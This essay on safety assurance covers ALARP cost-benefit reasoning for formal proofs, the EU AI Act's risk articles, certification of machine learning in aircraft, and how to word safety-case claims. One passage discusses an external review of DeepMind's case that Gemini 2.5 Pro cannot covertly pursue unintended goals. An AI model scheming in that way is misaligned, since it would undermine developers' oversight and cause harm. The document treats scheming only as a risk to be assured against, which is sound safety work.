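British safety law takes expense into account by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side collapsed on a stretch of underground road that the mine's owners had not supported. Lord Justice Asquith held that the phrase is narrower than "physically possible". An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

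An employer can therefore lawfully leave out a possible precaution if its cost far exceeds its benefit, but not if the cost is only slightly higher. The courts have never said what ratio of cost to benefit is grossly disproportionate, but at the Sizewell B inquiry the safety regulator suggested that employers should spend up to three times the benefit on protecting workers.

Suppose that a factory robot's control program might contain a defect that a proof would rule out. Someone estimates that the defect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a worker in any year, and the robot will run for 20 years. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit of the proof is

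$$20 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times £2\text{ million} = £40{,}000.$$

With a factor of three, the duty extends to precautions that cost up to £120,000. Suppose that in 2024 the proof would have cost £600,000, with £30,000 for the specification and £570,000 for the proof work. The employer could lawfully have declined it. If AI agents then reduce the cost of the proof work to £30,000, the total falls to £60,000. This is still more than the benefit but no longer grossly disproportionate to it, so the employer now has to pay for the proof, even though the robot and the law are the same as before.

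The weak point of the calculation is the 1 in 1,000 chance. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the benefit falls to £4,000, the limit falls to £12,000, and the employer needn't buy the proof. There is usually no way to measure such a probability for software, and the 1997 nuclear committee singled out ALARP as difficult to apply to software. But uncertainty doesn't automatically favour the employer, who has to show in court that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

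Ashmore shows that engineers who assume software hardly ever fails can spend money on the wrong part of a system. In one example, a system fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if another part fails. The backup fails with probability $10^{-2}$ and the other part with probability $10^{-5}$. If the engineers give the program an absurdly low failure probability such as $10^{-31}$, the other part seems to cause all the risk, so they spend their money there. If they can justify only $10^{-2}$ for the program, it and its backup fail together with probability $10^{-4}$, which is ten times the risk from the other part, so the money should go to the software or its backup.

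Falling proof costs affect the British duty more than any of the other rules. ONR, for example, expects companies to explain why further measures for a computer-based safety system would not be reasonably practicable, and an explanation based on the price of a proof in 2024 may no longer hold.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Article 9 requires suppliers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Read by itself, this phrase exempts suppliers only from measures that are technically impossible. On that reading, the employer in the robot example could not have cited cost as a reason to decline the £600,000 proof, because the proof was feasible.

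Elsewhere, the article is less strict. It covers only risks that suppliers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information, and it allows risks to remain if the supplier judges them acceptable. A supplier could argue that spending £600,000 to prevent a very small risk isn't reasonable. The Act doesn't specify how much weight to give cost, and it has no equivalent of the gross-disproportion test. Statistical evidence does fit the Act well, since suppliers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set beforehand.

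Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which, taken literally, would mean regardless of cost. The article requires no formal proof and sets no maximum failure rate, so much depends on the technical standards meant to supply the details.

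The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Courts have therefore not yet had to decide what "technically feasible" means.

Aircraft and cars are largely outside these articles because the Act leaves them to their own regulators, who must take its requirements into account when they write new rules. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Those with the most capable models must evaluate them and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which doesn't amount to certifying that a model is aligned.

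### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C works badly for neural networks because it requires developers to trace code to requirements. A trained network's behaviour comes from its parameters, and no requirement explains why one of them is 0.37 instead of 0.38. Tests that reach every branch of the code don't help much either, because the code is mostly loops that multiply and add. A handful of inputs can exercise all of it without revealing much about what the network has learned.

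Two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first edition is for models that engineers train and then freeze, so it doesn't cover systems that keep learning in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works alongside people, and opened its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI to consultation in November 2025. None of these is yet as settled a route to certification as DO-178C is for ordinary software.

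EASA's guidance is built around "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the choice of data, the training and the testing of the model. The same substitution has less to support it here, because learned systems have hardly any service history in roles comparable to those where conventional aircraft software has decades. The guidance also asks applicants to quantify how well performance will carry over to new data. Like any test result, such a bound is useful only for data similar to what the engineers collected.

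A better rule would require applicants to explain why a proof is missing. Verifiers can prove precise properties of small networks like those in ACAS Xu in minutes, so an applicant who offers only test results for one should have to justify that choice, and learning assurance would be a poor justification. For a camera that has to recognise a runway in fog, the lack of a specification is a good reason to have no proof, and learning assurance is the best available evidence.

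### How to word four kinds of claim

A supplier's assurance case can make these differences clear even where the rules do not, but a vague claim is difficult to review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted to know how long the claim would remain valid.

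Each claim should therefore name the property, the exact version of the system, the conditions of use and, where it matters, an expiry date. The version matters especially for AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products depend on models that another company can update without notice. The wording of each claim depends on the evidence.

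A claim that somebody has proved should include its assumptions:

> The supplier has proved that version 2.3 of the message parser, compiled for the flight computer's processor, never reads or writes outside its own memory for any message of up to 64 kilobytes, assuming that the processor follows its published model.

A machine can recheck the proof, but people have to review the rest. A verification specialist from outside the project should read the specification and the processor model, and an engineer who knows the aircraft should confirm that longer messages can't arrive. In US aviation, designated engineering representatives do much of the official oversight. Manufacturers employ these representatives, and the FAA approves them. Rushby notes that they know their systems well, though the arrangement may look like a conflict of interest.

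A claim based on testing needs a number, a confidence level and a description of the tests:

> With 95% confidence, version 4.1 of the shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, given 30,000 failure-free simulated demands drawn from the plant's expected faults.

An independent statistician should check the calculation and whether the trials were independent. Plant operators can better judge whether the simulated faults resemble real ones. Someone must also confirm that the testers would have noticed every failure and that nobody changed the software during the test.

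When a runtime monitor enforces the claim, the sentence should make clear that the guarantee doesn't depend on the complex component:

> The monitor keeps the drone inside the fence whatever the flight controller commands, as long as the position error stays below 2 metres, the motors cannot accelerate the drone at more than 5 m/s², and the brakes slow it at 4 m/s² or more.

A control engineer should review the proof and the three limits, and test the brakes in the strongest permitted wind. A security specialist should try to reach the monitor through the flight controller.

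Suppliers often leave out what they don't claim, although readers need it as much as the rest. The reason should be part of the sentence:

> The supplier does not claim that the vehicle detects every pedestrian, because the cameras cannot see a person who is completely hidden.

> The supplier has not proved the route planner correct. In November 2026 it estimated that a proof would cost £400,000, including £250,000 for the specification. It will obtain a new estimate by November 2027.

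A cheaper proof could change the claim about the route planner, but no budget would change the one about pedestrians. The regulator, or whoever accepts the remaining risk, should review these sentences. In the arrangement that Lee and colleagues describe for AI, developers build the safety case, and a government body or accredited third party validates it. That reviewer should check the reasons and confirm that no other claim in the case implicitly depends on something the supplier has declined to claim. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether its case was meant to cover people deliberately misusing a scheming model, or harm from ordinary mistakes, which the case could have made clear with one sentence on each.
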